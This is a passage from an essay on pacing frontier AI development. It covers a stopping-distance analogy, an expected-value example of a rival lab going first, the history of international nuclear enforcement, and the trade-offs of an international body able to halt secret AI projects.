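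Slowing down is enough only if the driver can see far enough ahead to stop. On a dry road, a typical driver needs about 80 metres to stop from 90 kilometres an hour, 75 metres from 85, and 35 metres from 50. If the driver can see 50 metres ahead, then 50 kilometres an hour is safe and 85 isn't. In Häggström's fog, drivers can hardly see their own hands, so no useful speed is safe, and a driver who slows down but never stops still reaches the edge. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks the risk of losing control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back. He and Häggström therefore disagree partly about how much warning developers can get from tests.

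Delay can also have irreversible effects. Patients who die during a pause do not benefit from a later cure, and a company that waits may let a less careful rival go first. If the rival's step in the numerical example had a 30 percent chance of going wrong instead of 10, the average result of the rival going first would be 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 500 = −80, or −90 including the loss from waiting. Even with perfect research, waiting would then be better than acting now only if the rival had less than about a 24 percent chance of going first. An agreement that binds the rival can therefore help more than a better safety test.

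Somebody has to enforce such an agreement, and past attempts show how hard it is to give an enforcer the right amount of power. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would control dangerous nuclear work everywhere, and no country would be able to veto punishments for violations. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, fearing that it would preserve the American monopoly. The weaker International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, can inspect and report but can't force a country to comply. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

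A body strong enough to stop every secret AI project would need to inspect every large computing centre and overrule governments. Whoever took control of it could use those powers to suppress opponents, and might create the kind of lock-in it was supposed to prevent. Its founders could reduce the danger by limiting it to the largest computing centres, requiring several rival countries to approve any shutdown, and making its powers expire unless members renewed them. Each safeguard would also make the body slower or easier to evade.
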